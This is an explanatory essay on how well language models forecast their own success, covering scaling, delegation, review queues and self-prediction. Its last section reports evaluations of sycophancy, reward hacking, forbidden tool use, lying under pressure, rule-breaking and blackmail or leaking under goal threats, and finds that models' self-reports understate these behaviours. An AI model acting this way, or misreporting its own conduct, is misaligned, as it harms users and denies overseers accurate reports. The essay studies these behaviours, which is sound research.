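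In the medical study, confidence rose with model size in some families. Qwen3-VL's accuracy rose from 56% to 65% between its 2-billion and 32-billion versions, and agreement among its answers rose from 86% to 95%, so the gap between agreement and accuracy stayed at 30 points. If agreement had stayed at 86%, the gap would have shrunk to 21 points. For LLaVA-NeXT, accuracy rose by only 4 points between the 7-billion and 34-billion versions while agreement rose by 11, so overconfidence increased. InternVL3's largest version was less accurate than its middle one. Across 15 comparisons between a smaller and a larger model, calibration improved in eight and worsened in seven.

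Xia and colleagues suggest that some earlier researchers found stronger trends because they looked at only one or two kinds of confidence. The choice of questions also matters. Averaged across their models, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.15 on science questions and 0.61 on PopQA, a set of factual questions, while AUROC was nearly the same on both, at 0.64 and 0.66. Comparing a small model's results on the science questions with a large model's results on PopQA would therefore give a badly wrong picture of how scale affects confident error.

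### What happens when accuracy is equal

Hager and colleagues' comparison controls for the effect of accuracy. They trained probes on three models' activations to predict whether each model's answers were right. The training questions were easy, and every model got more than 90% of them right. They then tested the probes on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam.

On the full exam, larger models had better Brier scores. For probes that read the activations after the answer, the scores were 0.423 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.387 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.265 for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. But accuracy also rose from 37% to 53% to 68%. On the 1,436 questions that all three models got right or all three got wrong, every model had an accuracy of 54.3%, and the larger models had worse scores. UNC is then the same for all three models, so the larger models must have had a higher REL, a lower RES or both.

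This doesn't show that scale makes self-knowledge worse. The confidence came from probes, not from the models' own statements. Hager and colleagues also trained probes on versions of the models that they had deliberately made less certain, by adding noise or by making them partly forget the easy questions. With those probes, Brier scores showed no consistent trend with size. Part of the original trend may therefore come from how the ordinary probes learned, since a probe trained on few failures has little chance to learn to recognize them.

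The selection of questions may also favour smaller models. A question that all three models get wrong may be far beyond the 8-billion-parameter model but only just beyond the 14-billion one, and near misses are probably harder to recognise. The researchers note that their method leaves mostly questions that are either easy enough for every model or too hard for all of them.

Finally, the three models come from three developers, so they differ in much more than size. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) found a large difference between two small commercial models, Claude Haiku and Gemini Lite. They scored students' work with similar accuracy (91.7% and 89.5%), but Haiku's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.857, while Gemini Lite's had 0.678 and took only three distinct values. Barkan and colleagues likewise found that ranking improved in newer and larger Claude models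 but not across models in general.

### More reasoning

Models can also use more computation on each question by reasoning for longer. Hobor and colleagues tested this with nine reasoning models, most at low, medium and high effort. Across all nine, more effort made no significant difference to accuracy or to how often the intervals contained the true value, though the intervals got wider.

The effect of reasoning effort varied by model. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 71% at low effort to 37% at high effort, while DeepSeek-Reasoner's rose from 6% to 24%. DeepSeek-Reasoner's increase is misleading because the two figures cover different sets of questions. At low effort, it gave no valid answer to 89% of the questions because it used up its token allowance before replying, and the few it did answer were probably easier. At high effort, it answered all of them.

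*Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests that larger models settle on their confidence earlier. The paper's score weights confidence at six points in the reasoning, positively for early points and negatively for late ones. Confidence that never changes scores 0, and confidence that rises steadily from 0% to 100% scores −0.70. After reinforcement learning on science questions, the score was −0.033 for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, −0.012 for one with 4 billion and +0.031 for one with 8 billion. These scores are all near 0, so average confidence was about as high early in the reasoning as at the end. On hard mathematics, where confidence built up during the reasoning, the score also rose with size, from −0.52 to −0.46.

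Early confidence can be justified, since a larger model may reach the right answer sooner, and the score doesn't account for correctness. But responses with premature confidence contained more logical shortcuts. If confidence is high before most of the reasoning happens, the reasoning has less chance to lower it on questions the model will get wrong.

On Michael and colleagues' lifespan questions, however, reasoning models adjusted their confidence to difficulty much better than other models did. The comparison was between different models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

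### The newest models

The most capable models can still have low resolution on an unfamiliar task. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six models could tell which answer came from a teenager. The correlation between confidence and being right was only 0.12 for Claude Fable 5. It was negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and the older GPT-4o, so those three tended to be more confident when they were wrong. DeepSeek V4's confidence barely varied from its average of 88%. Average confidence ranged from 62% to 88% between models, and a confidence rating was much better evidence of which model gave it than of whether the answer was right.

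Capable models also differ in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge on which models can decline to answer. Of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, the firm measures the share it answers wrongly instead of declining. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, although only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly. In October, the firm had reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Opus 5.5 and Carbon are only one point apart on the firm's overall index of capability, so general ability probably doesn't explain the difference in their rates.

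The guessing rate measures a model's willingness to answer, not the probability it states. If two models each fail to answer 40 of 100 questions correctly, one with a rate of 59% gives about 24 wrong answers and one with a rate of 4% gives about two. But the first model's forecasts would be well calibrated if it attached an accurate probability, such as 10%, to each guess. The second could be declining many questions it would have got right, and a model that declined every question would have a guessing rate of zero.

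Some recent models claim to know less than they do. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Nie, 2026) tested models on 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, share prices and interest-rate decisions. GPT-5 answered 76% correctly but claimed to know only 38%, and it was right on 61% of the facts it said it didn't know. Chance accuracy was about 27%. If all three percentages describe the same facts, GPT-5 must have been right on nearly everything it claimed to know, so its claims still separated those facts from ones it often got wrong. Models sometimes claimed too much as well, including knowledge of facts from up to seven quarters after their measured knowledge ended.

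In a quick experiment published in December, Variengien (2026, *LLMs don't know who they are*) asked models to estimate their own scores on the Epoch Capability Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Here too, recent models underestimated their general ability. Their estimates also failed to distinguish a strong model from a weaker one, since Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, and Haiku 5.5, from Anthropic's smallest tier, gave similar estimates.

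The models hardly changed their estimates when Variengien let them search the web and write code to test themselves. Most of the changes they did make came from working out when their training data ended and inferring that they must be newer than that. He suggests that models base their view of themselves more on descriptions of older AI systems in their training data than on their own experience. If so, their self-estimates will tend to lag behind their abilities as models improve, much as a fixed forecast of 90% becomes too low once a model succeeds 95% of the time.

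A model can underestimate its overall ability and still overestimate its chance on a particular hard problem, so this is consistent with the overconfidence of coding agents and of ChatGPT on open conjectures. But evaluators can't assume every self-estimate is too high. A correction that always lowers forecasts would make GPT-5's claims about its knowledge less accurate.

### What a fair test of scaling needs

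A fair test would give each model tasks that are as hard for it as the other models' tasks are for them. Researchers could run every model several times on a large pool of tasks to estimate its chance of success on each one, then choose a set for each model with the same mix of chances, for example ranging from 20% to 100% and averaging 60%. Every model would then have a UNC of 0.24 and the same best achievable AUROC, so any difference in Brier scores would come from REL or RES. This is stricter than Hager and colleagues' method, which equalizes accuracy but may leave the questions harder for one model than for another.

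The larger models would get different, harder tasks, so a difference in forecasts could come from the kind of task. Researchers should therefore also compare the models on one shared set of tasks, using AUROC because it doesn't depend directly on the success rate. They should use the same prompt and confidence measure throughout, and compare models within a family, where training differs less. If some models leave questions unanswered, the comparison should include only the questions that all of them answered.

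The results should give REL and RES separately, along with the average and spread of the forecasts at each model size. If REL falls while the forecasts stay the same, higher accuracy is the reason.

A test also needs enough failures. Qwen2.5 14B got only about 104 of the 1,271 ARC questions wrong, and more capable models would get fewer wrong. Ranking is as hard to measure when failures are rare as when successes are rare, so harder tasks would help by producing more failures in the same number of attempts.

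## Delegation: which failure costs more

Someone who is deciding whether to delegate a task has to turn the model's forecast into a yes or a no. Suppose that a success gains them 1, a failure costs them L, and a task they don't delegate earns 0. If the model's chance of success is p, delegating earns an average of

p − (1 − p)L

which is above zero when

p > L / (1 + L)

If a failure does as much harm as a success does good, L is 1 and delegating is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 50%. If a failure does three times as much harm, the threshold is 75%.

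### The three invented models at different stakes

At L = 3, a user who takes the forecasts at face value gives Model A no tasks and earns 0, because its 60% forecast is below the threshold. Models B and C forecast at least 85% on everything, so each gets all 100 tasks. Each succeeds at 60 and fails at 40, which earns the user 60 − 3 × 40, or −60.

After recalibration, only Model B's better 50 tasks, now at 84%, are above the threshold. Delegating them earns 42 − 3 × 8 = 18. Models A and C are both at 60%, so they receive no tasks and earn 0.

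The table repeats the calculation for other values of L.

| L | Threshold | A, face value | B, face value | C, face value | A or C, recalibrated | B, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 25% | +47 | +47 | +47 | +47 | +47 |
| 1 | 50% | +20 | +20 | +20 | +20 | +34 |
| 3 | 75% | 0 | −60 | −60 | 0 | +18 |
| 9 | 90% | 0 | −30 | −300 | 0 | 0 |

A user who knew every outcome in advance would earn 60 at any value of L. For Model C at L = 3, low resolution reduces earnings from 60 to 0, and confident error reduces them further to −60. At L = 1, C's low resolution still reduces earnings by 40, but its confident error has no effect, because delegating everything is the best choice when every task has a 60% chance of success.

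As the stakes rise, the loss from confident error grows without limit, and C loses another 40 each time L increases by 1. The loss from low resolution can never exceed the 60 successes, because a user with well-calibrated forecasts can always decline to delegate.

Resolution also has no value when the stakes are very low or very high. B's ranking affects decisions only when L is between 0.56 and 5.25, because both of its groups are worth delegating below that range and neither is above it. B's advantage over Model A is largest at L = 1.5, where B earns 30 after recalibration and A earns 0.

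*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) treats the same split formally. It gives an exact expression for the payoff lost through miscalibration, and upper and lower bounds on the payoff lost because cases with the same forecast have different true chances. In its experiments, these quantities were better than common metrics at showing how much recalibration or further training could gain.

A user who doesn't delegate often does the work alone, which changes L. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), a user who delegates pays 0.10 and receives 1.00 if the agent succeeds, while a user who works alone earns 0.50. Compared with working alone, a success gains 0.40 and a failure costs 0.60, so L is 1.5 and the threshold is 60%. The agent knows whether its chance of success is 85% or 15%, and it may lie. If it reports 85% on a hard task, a user who believes it earns an average of 0.45 less than by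 working alone.

In this game, the user has to delegate a task to learn whether the agent would have succeeded at it. The same is often true in practice, which makes recalibration harder. Someone who never delegates tasks with low forecasts never finds out whether those forecasts were right.

Users might eventually notice that a model's forecasts are too high, but they may be slow to act on it. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people used a simulated AI system for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. People delegated mainly according to how accurate they believed the system was. They changed those beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as fast as Bayes' rule prescribes. They also carried beliefs between tasks, so a final accuracy estimate that was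 10 points higher on one task predicted a starting estimate 3 to 4 points higher on the next.

Suppose a user believes Model C's 99% forecast as firmly as if ten past tasks supported it. If C then succeeds at 60% of new tasks, updating by Bayes' rule lowers the belief below 75% after about 16 of them. A user who gives each outcome half the weight needs about 32. At L = 3, each task loses 0.6 on average, so the slower user loses about 19 in total, instead of about 10.

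### Models that choose their own contracts

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models make good decisions using their own forecasts. They offered each model nine contracts to write Python functions, one at a time. A correct submission earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1, so L was 1. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned the result. All of this stayed in its context for the next decision. The instructions warned that some tasks were very hard and that accepting a contract and failing was a sign of overconfidence.

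The researchers built the contracts from 271 tasks that every model solved and 193 that every model failed. They used each of the 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable tasks once, so half the contracts were solvable overall. Accepting all of them or none would earn nothing on average, while perfect choices would earn $0.50 per contract. The design leaves out tasks that only some models can solve, which are probably harder to judge.

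The models' decisions were close to rational given their forecasts. When the researchers grouped the decisions by how much money the model had at the time, nearly every decision fitted a rule of accepting above the group's threshold and declining below it. But the forecasts were too high, so the models accepted too many contracts.

Some models learned to accept fewer contracts. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half, and its profits rose, although it ranked the tasks no better than before. GPT-4.1's ranking improved slightly, but it hardly changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 had the largest profit increases, but their ranking improved only a little.

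Profits can rise without better ranking because a model gets no benefit from its ranking until it declines something. With half the tasks solvable, the average profit per contract is

0.5 × (share of solvable tasks accepted − share of unsolvable tasks accepted)

A model that accepts everything earns 0.5 × (1 − 1), or nothing. Suppose it ranks tasks as well as Model B, which gives its higher forecast to 70% of the tasks it can solve and 20% of those it can't. Using its existing forecasts to accept only the higher-ranked tasks, the model would earn 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.2), or $0.25 per contract, which is half of what it would earn with perfect knowledge.

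Claude Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate fell much more than its forecasts did, and every model still forecast a success rate above 50% after nine contracts. The researchers explain this by risk aversion. To maximise average profit, a model should accept any contract with a chance of success above 50%, but the models' thresholds were higher. A threshold of 70%, for instance, means the model weighs a $1 loss about 2.3 times as heavily as a $1 gain. The same behaviour would appear if models discounted their own stated forecasts, so the experiment can't establish that they dislike risk.

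Barkan and colleagues also point out that poor self-forecasts can limit harm. A failed step in a cyberattack may expose the attacker, so an AI agent that knew in advance which steps would fail would be more dangerous.

### What low resolution costs after recalibration

Even with perfectly calibrated forecasts, a user may have to give up many correct answers to avoid wrong ones. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated 25,000 answers, of which 25% were wrong. They drew confidence scores for right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions, chosen to resemble published results for language models, and recalibrated the scores, which had an AUROC of 0.71. They then had the simulated model abstain below a confidence threshold, which they raised until the model answered only 5% of all questions wrongly.

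Reaching that 5% error target meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. Out of 100 questions, the model would answer about 36 correctly and 5 incorrectly, and would abstain on 59, including 39 it would have got right. About 12% of its answers would be wrong, because the 5% is a share of all the questions, including those it abstains on.

Meeting the target is better than answering everything when L is above about 2, because it yields 36 − 5L per 100 questions rather than 75 − 25L. In the simulation, meeting the target means withholding any answer with less than about an 82% chance of being right, which is the best policy for someone with an L of about 4.6.

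Better ranking means discarding fewer correct answers to meet the same target, about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and less than 5% at 0.95 or more. Yona and colleagues found that published AUROCs for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. They conclude that recent models have become more accurate mainly by learning more facts, and much less by getting better at recognising what they don't know.

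AUROC alone doesn't determine how many correct answers a model must withhold to reduce its errors. A model that gets 25% of questions wrong might give half its wrong answers its lowest confidence and the other half the same confidence as its right answers. Its AUROC would be 0.75. It could cut its errors to 12.5% of questions without withholding any correct answers, but cutting them to 5% would mean withholding 60% of its correct answers. Yona and colleagues therefore recommend plotting correct answers against errors at every threshold.

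Real models abstain at very different rates. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) gave four models the chance to abstain after choosing an answer. All four abstained more often when their answer was wrong, by 3 to 22 percentage points depending on the model and the questions. On one set of factual questions, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B were about equally accurate, at 64% and 65%, but GPT-4o abstained on 65% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones, while Qwen abstained on 7% and 13%.

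With these choices, GPT-4o would score about +17 per 100 questions at L = 1 and about +5 at L = 3, while Qwen would score about +30 and about −31. A model can't set the right level of caution without information about how much an error would harm its user.

### Expressing doubt instead of abstaining

Yona and colleagues propose that models should keep answering but say how sure they are. Their goal, which they call faithful uncertainty, is for a model's wording to match its internal confidence. They measure internal confidence by sampling the model repeatedly and finding the share of replies that don't contradict its answer. They measure expressed confidence by how likely a reader would think the answer is to be correct, judging only by the wording. On their scale, 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to internal confidence, and current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

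Suppose a user gains 1 point from a right answer and loses L points from a wrong one. If a model withholds 100 answers that each have a 60% chance of being right, nobody gains anything. If it states them as certain, a user with L = 1 gains 20 points on average, and a user with L = 3 loses 60. If it states them as 60% likely, the first user relies on them and gains 20, and the second ignores them and gains 0. Expressing doubt is at least as good as either alternative for both users, because it lets the person who knows the stakes decide how likely an answer must be before relying on it.

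But a hedge doesn't help much with a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a company should send a payment. The person with L = 3 still can't tell the 60 right answers from the 40 wrong ones, so unless checking is easy, they are no better off than if the model had abstained. In the simulation, a user who needed errors below 5% would have to ignore the same 52% of correct answers, even if the model had hedged them honestly.

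Faithful wording can also be wrong. If a model gives the same answer nine times out of ten but is right only 60% of the time, it states its confidence faithfully by saying 90%, and someone with L = 3 who trusts that figure will lose. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can remove them.

They argue that agents need faithful uncertainty even more than chatbots do, because agents must decide when to search, whether to believe what they find and when to stop. These are also yes-or-no decisions, but for some of them a mistake in one direction does little harm. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and a search loses 0.2 but always finds the right answer. An agent should then search whenever its chance of being right is below 95%. With Model A's forecasts, it searches on every question and scores 80 points over 100 questions.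 With perfect self-knowledge, it would search only on the 40 questions that need it and score 92. With Model C's forecasts, it never searches and scores −60. In this case, confident error does more harm than low resolution, because the agent skips searches it needs instead of making some it doesn't.

One objection to the proposal is that people prefer decisive answers. Yona and colleagues reply that a model can express doubt about a single date or line of code without hedging everything. Another objection is that models may already represent which answers are true, so better probes could recover most of what is lost by abstaining. Yona and colleagues doubt that this holds for obscure facts. The earlier probe results for Qwen3-14B partly support both sides, since the probe added resolution on ordinary factual questions but very little on obscure ones.

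### Scoring forecasts across many stakes

An evaluator often doesn't know what L will be for a model's users. *BAS* introduces a score, the Behavioral Alignment Score, that averages the payoff over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A threshold of t corresponds to L = t / (1 − t), and the model answers whenever its stated confidence s is at least t. Integrating the payoff from 0 to s gives

- s for a right answer
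- s + ln(1 − s) for a wrong answer

If a model states a chance s of being right and its true chance is p, its average score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s). This is highest when s equals p, so honest forecasts score best. The penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as s approaches 1. A wrong answer scores −0.32 when stated at 60% and −3.62 when stated at 99%.

Models A, B and C score 0.23, −0.01 and −0.85. After recalibration, B rises to 0.31 and C to 0.23, while a perfect forecaster with the same accuracy would score 0.60. These scores rank the models in the same order as the Brier score, but with a much wider gap between B and C, because C is so often wrong when it forecasts 99%.

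Two models with similar scores on common measures can differ greatly on BAS. On SimpleQA's obscure factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium had nearly the same calibration error (0.68 and 0.69) and nearly the same error rates when their answers were ranked by confidence. Llama's BAS was much lower (−2.97, against −1.26 for Mistral) because it stated more of its wrong answers with confidence close to 100%.

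The paper also reports the effect of isotonic regression on five models on SimpleQA. The last two columns below show the result of applying the formula to each model's accuracy.

| Model | As stated | Recalibrated | Always forecasting the base rate | Perfect forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −3.86 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.09 |
| Phi-4 | −3.63 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.97 | 0.024 | 0.020 | 0.19 |
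| Grok-3 Mini | −0.88 | 0.026 | 0.021 | 0.20 |
| GPT-oss-120B | −0.66 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.12 |

Recalibration removed almost all of the loss, but the corrected forecasts were only about as useful as repeating the base rate. On these questions, confident error caused a loss of between 0.7 and 3.9 per question, and low resolution caused a loss of at most 0.2.

The difference is so large partly because the score includes extreme stakes. The tenth of thresholds that correspond to an L above 9 account for about 61% of the penalty for a wrong answer at 99%. An evaluator who knows roughly how harmful errors will be should weight the thresholds accordingly, which the paper's method allows.

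The results were also much better on medical exam questions, where DeepSeek-R1 got 92% right and scored 0.76 without correction. Always forecasting 92% would have scored 0.72, so the model's confidence carried some useful information.

### When an overconfident agent is still worth using

In economics, an organisation can sometimes do better by delegating to someone overconfident. *Confidence and Organizations* (Espitia, 2026) models an employee who sees private information and makes a decision for an organisation whose goals may differ from their own. In this model, an overconfident employee knows the base rates but reads too much into the private information, and so draws conclusions that are too extreme.

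In Espitia's numerical example, the right action is either 0 or 10, with equal probability. The employee sees a signal that is correct 80% of the time, and the organisation loses the squared distance between the chosen action and the right one. The employee prefers moderate actions, ideally 3 when the right action is 0 and 6.3 when it is 10. Espitia gives the organisation's payoffs from deciding alone and from using a fully overconfident employee with these preferences. The other figures follow from the same assumptions.

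| Who decides | Employee shares the organisation's goals | Employee prefers moderate actions |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation, without the signal | −25 | −25 |
| A well-calibrated employee | −16 | −20.1 |
| A fully overconfident employee | −20 | −17.9 |

When goals are shared, overconfidence makes decisions worse, but delegating still beats ignoring the signal. When the employee prefers moderate actions, overconfidence helps. For example, the organisation would want an action of 2 or 8, depending on the signal. A well-calibrated employee chooses 3.7 or 5.7, while an overconfident one chooses 3 or 6.3, which is closer to what the organisation wants. Espitia shows that a well-calibrated employee is best only if the expected disagreement with the organisation is the same whatever signal the employee sees.

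The model also suggests why low resolution can make delegation pointless. An employee who ignores the signal does no better than the organisation would alone, and does worse if their preferences are biased on average.

Espitia's argument for overconfidence doesn't carry over directly to current AI models. Their forecasts tend to be too high on average and to respond too little to difficulty, whereas his overconfident employee's forecasts are right on average and respond too much. The risk aversion in Barkan and colleagues' experiment is a closer parallel. If L is 1 and a model accepts only contracts it gives at least a 70% chance of success, then with accurate forecasts it would decline profitable contracts with a 60% chance. Slightly inflated forecasts would offset this caution, but the models' forecasts were inflated by more than that at first.

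### Whether models ask for help on the right problems

A model can also delegate by calling a tool instead of answering alone. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, tested nine open reasoning models on two sets of 1,000 questions that required combining several facts. Each model first answered without tools, so the researchers could see which questions it could solve alone. It then saw the questions again and chose between answering and calling a search or retrieval tool. The researchers recorded the choice but never ran the tool.

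By default, the models called the tool slightly more often on questions they had failed than on the others, by a median of 5.6 percentage points. The gap ranged from −2.5 to 26.6 points across the 18 combinations of model and question set.

The researchers then stopped each model at the end of its reasoning, inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer", and let it continue. The models used the tool more often after the statement of doubt than after the statement of confidence, by a median of 20.6 points. But only a median of 42% of the changed decisions were appropriate, meaning the model switched to the tool on a question it had failed or away from it on one it had solved. That was just 2 points better than changing the same number of decisions at random. In two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference in tool use was larger,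 at 53 to 70 points, but the changes were no better targeted.

Inserting a sentence of doubt acts much like lowering every forecast by the same amount. It changes how often a model delegates but hardly changes which questions it delegates. This is partly because the test inserts the same sentence for every question, so the sentence contains no information about which ones are hard. A model that always followed it would do exactly as well as chance. To do better, a model would have to combine the sentence with its own sense of how hard each question is.

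The researchers also replaced the tool with a free expert that, according to the prompt, always returned a correct answer. A model that is less than 100% confident should always ask such an expert. The models still answered 19% to 96% of the questions themselves, and had failed 11% to 45% of those questions when working unaided. Difficulty writing a search query can't explain this, but the models may not have believed the description of the expert.

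Agents can also make the opposite mistake, getting help when they would do better alone. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) gave agents access to a specialist model that was worse at astronomy questions than the agents' own underlying model. The agents rarely declined to use it. To choose well between working alone and getting help, an agent has to forecast both its own success and the helper's, and it can be wrong about either.

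The strong reaction to inserted sentences could still be useful. Saxena and Upadhyay suggest basing the sentence on a better estimate of uncertainty, such as a probe's output or disagreement among sampled answers. The sentence would then express doubt mainly on questions the model was likely to fail, and a model that simply followed it would delegate more of those questions.

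## Monitoring: review queues and a model's forecasts of its own behaviour

A team reviewing a model's work can check a fixed number of results, starting with those that have the lowest forecasts of success, or every result with a forecast below some threshold. Low resolution does more harm under the first rule, and confident error does more under the second.

### The same forecasts under two review rules

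Suppose Models A, B and C have each finished their 100 tasks and failed 40. A team with time to check 50 results per model takes the 50 with the lowest forecasts. For Model B, these are the tasks forecast at 85%, which include 32 of its failures. A and C each give all their tasks the same forecast, so the team has to pick at random and finds about 20 failures for each.

Suppose the team checks every result with a forecast below 80%. It checks nothing from B or C, so it misses all 40 failures from each. It checks everything from A and finds all 40 failures, but the forecasts haven't saved it any work.

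| Model | Failures found in the 50 lowest forecasts | Results checked below 80% | Failures found below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | about 20 | 100 | 40 |
| B | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| C | about 20 | 0 | 0 |
| B, recalibrated | 32 | 50 | 32 |
| C, recalibrated | about 20 | 100 | 40 |

Recalibration does not change the second column. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) explains that, in general, only the order of the scores matters when the number of checks is fixed, so any strictly increasing correction selects the same results to check.

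A threshold depends on the probabilities themselves, as the payoff threshold for delegation did. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives one from costs. Checking a result is worthwhile when its chance of being right is below

1 − r − c / L

Here r is the chance that a checked result is still wrong, c is the cost of a check and L is the cost of an error. If 5% of checked results are still wrong, a check costs $3 and an error costs $20, the threshold is 1 − 0.05 − 3/20, or 80%.

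At these prices, each check costs $4 on average, including the cost of errors it misses. Model A's 100 checks cost $400. Models B and C get no checks, and each model's 40 errors cost $800. Recalibration lowers the cost to $400 for C and $360 for B. B's better 50 tasks still go unchecked, and they contain eight errors. Correcting confident error therefore saves $400 for each of these two models, and B's resolution saves another $40.

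### When a ranked queue needs calibrated forecasts

Calibration doesn't matter for a ranked queue only if all the forecasts are wrong in the same way. Suppose one team handles the work of both A and B and can check 100 of the 200 results. A's forecast of 60% is lower than either of B's, so the team spends all its checks on A and finds 40 failures, no more than it would expect from picking at random. After recalibration, B's weaker group has the lowest forecast, 36%, so the team checks those 50 results and 50 of A's, and finds about 52 failures. When a queue mixes models, reviewers therefore tend to overlook the most overconfident ones.

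Calibration also matters when some errors do more harm than others. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that a queue should take account of the chance of an error, the damage it would do, how much a reviewer could do about it and the resources the check would take. Suppose errors in Model B's 98% group are five times as harmful as errors in its 85% group. The model's forecasts imply failure chances of 2% and 15%, so the 85% group looks more urgent (15 against 2 × 5 = 10). The true chances are 16% and 64%, so the team should check the 98% group first (16 × 5 = 80 against 64).

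Any ranking based on what a model writes can miss errors that look safe. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of financial question answering, tested which signals would flag such errors for review. A reviewer who checked a random 20% of the answers would catch about 20% of the confident wrong ones. For the same amount of review, rankings based on the models' outputs caught 7% to 25%, so some were worse than random, while probes of the models' internal activations caught 26% to 40%. The probes helped most with models that committed too firmly to their answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose outputs were already informative, a probe did no better than a combination of output signals.

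Asking a model to review its own work can fail more completely. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) simulated resource allocation and compared an agent that audited its own decisions with a separate auditing agent. The self-auditing agent flagged under 1% of its decisions on each of five policies, while the separate auditor flagged 7% to 62%, depending on the policy. These rates don't show how many flags were right, but an agent that flags almost nothing can't help a team decide what to check.

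### Asking a model how it would behave

Before deploying a model, a company may want to know how often it would lie under pressure or use a forbidden tool. Measuring this is expensive when tasks are long, and asking the model would be cheaper. Blandfort and Pawar tested whether the answers are informative, using nine evaluations and twelve model entries. Six were small or mid-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

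Six evaluations measured harmful behaviour:

- giving up a correct answer when a user objects (sycophancy)
- choosing an exam answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points (reward hacking)
- using a forbidden tool under pressure
- lying under pressure
- breaking an airline's rules for a persistent customer
- blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die, in scenarios that threaten the model's goals

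The other three measured demographic bias, accuracy on exam questions, and how often the airline agent handed a customer to a human.

The researchers divided each evaluation into conditions, such as exam subjects, measured how often the model showed the behaviour in each, and compared these rates with the model's predictions. They used one set of conditions to choose the prompts, wrote down their main claims, and then scored the predictions once on the remaining conditions.

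Because the outcomes are rates, correlation stands in for resolution here. It measures whether a model predicts higher rates for the conditions where its actual rates are higher. Signed bias, the average prediction minus the average measured rate, stands in for confident error. For a harmful behaviour, negative bias means that the model's predictions make it look safer than it is.

Suppose a model gives in to users 20%, 40% and 60% of the time in three subjects. If it predicts 5%, 10% and 15%, its predictions correlate perfectly with the actual rates but have a bias of −30 points, which multiplying each prediction by four would correct. If it predicts 40% every time, its predictions have no bias on average but don't show which subject is worst, like Model A's. If it predicts 0% every time, its predictions are biased and also don't show which subject is worst, like Model C's.

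Correlation, unlike Murphy's resolution, depends on whether forecasts point in the right direction. On sycophancy, some models rated themselves most resistant in the subjects where they gave in most. This pattern would raise a model's resolution, as it did for Yates's market analyst, but it lowers the correlation.

### Self-reports compared with other predictions

The table gives average results. Bias and error are in percentage points.

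| Prediction | Information given | Correlation | Bias | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | Description of the situation | +0.04 | −19 | 25 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | Description of the situation | +0.16 | −7 | 27 |
| The model, about itself | Exact test items | +0.24 | −9 | 23 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | Exact test items | +0.28 | −2 | 24 |
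| Other models, each about itself | Exact test items | +0.35 | −8 | 22 |
| Measured behaviour of other models | None from the model | +0.53 | −1 | 18 |

When given only a description, the models' self-reports predicted almost nothing about their behaviour. Showing the models the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24, which explains only about 6% of the variation in behaviour. Asking a model about itself had no clear benefit over asking it about "capable AI agents in general". The difference was 0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.10.

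Models given records of their own past behaviour reached a correlation of 0.19 in their predictions. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst, reached 0.28 with the same records. When the smaller models read one another's records, they predicted their own behaviour no better than that of other models, so the useful information was in the records.

On some evaluations, models behave so similarly that there is little for any of them to know about itself in particular. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in exam accuracy, and 10% in reward hacking, was specific to one model. But the figure was about 97% on evaluations of airline agents, and the correlation for self-reports there was still close to zero. This evidence is limited, because those evaluations had only seven test conditions and the models saw just the start of a long conversation.

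The same differences limit the best predictor in the table, other models' measured behaviour, which correlated at 0.89 with a model's reward hacking but at −0.09 with how often it broke the airline's rules. A company can use another model's test results for behaviours that models share, but has to test its own model for the rest.

### A bias towards looking safe

On average, self-reports understated each of the six harmful behaviours. The table shows the bias, in percentage points, when the models saw only a description.

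| Behaviour | Bias, about itself | Bias, about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | −8 | +5 |
| Reward hacking | −2 | +31 |
| Breaking the airline's rules | −12 | −5 |
| Using a forbidden tool | −42 | −35 |
| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 |
| Blackmail, leaking or lethal inaction | −33 | −17 |

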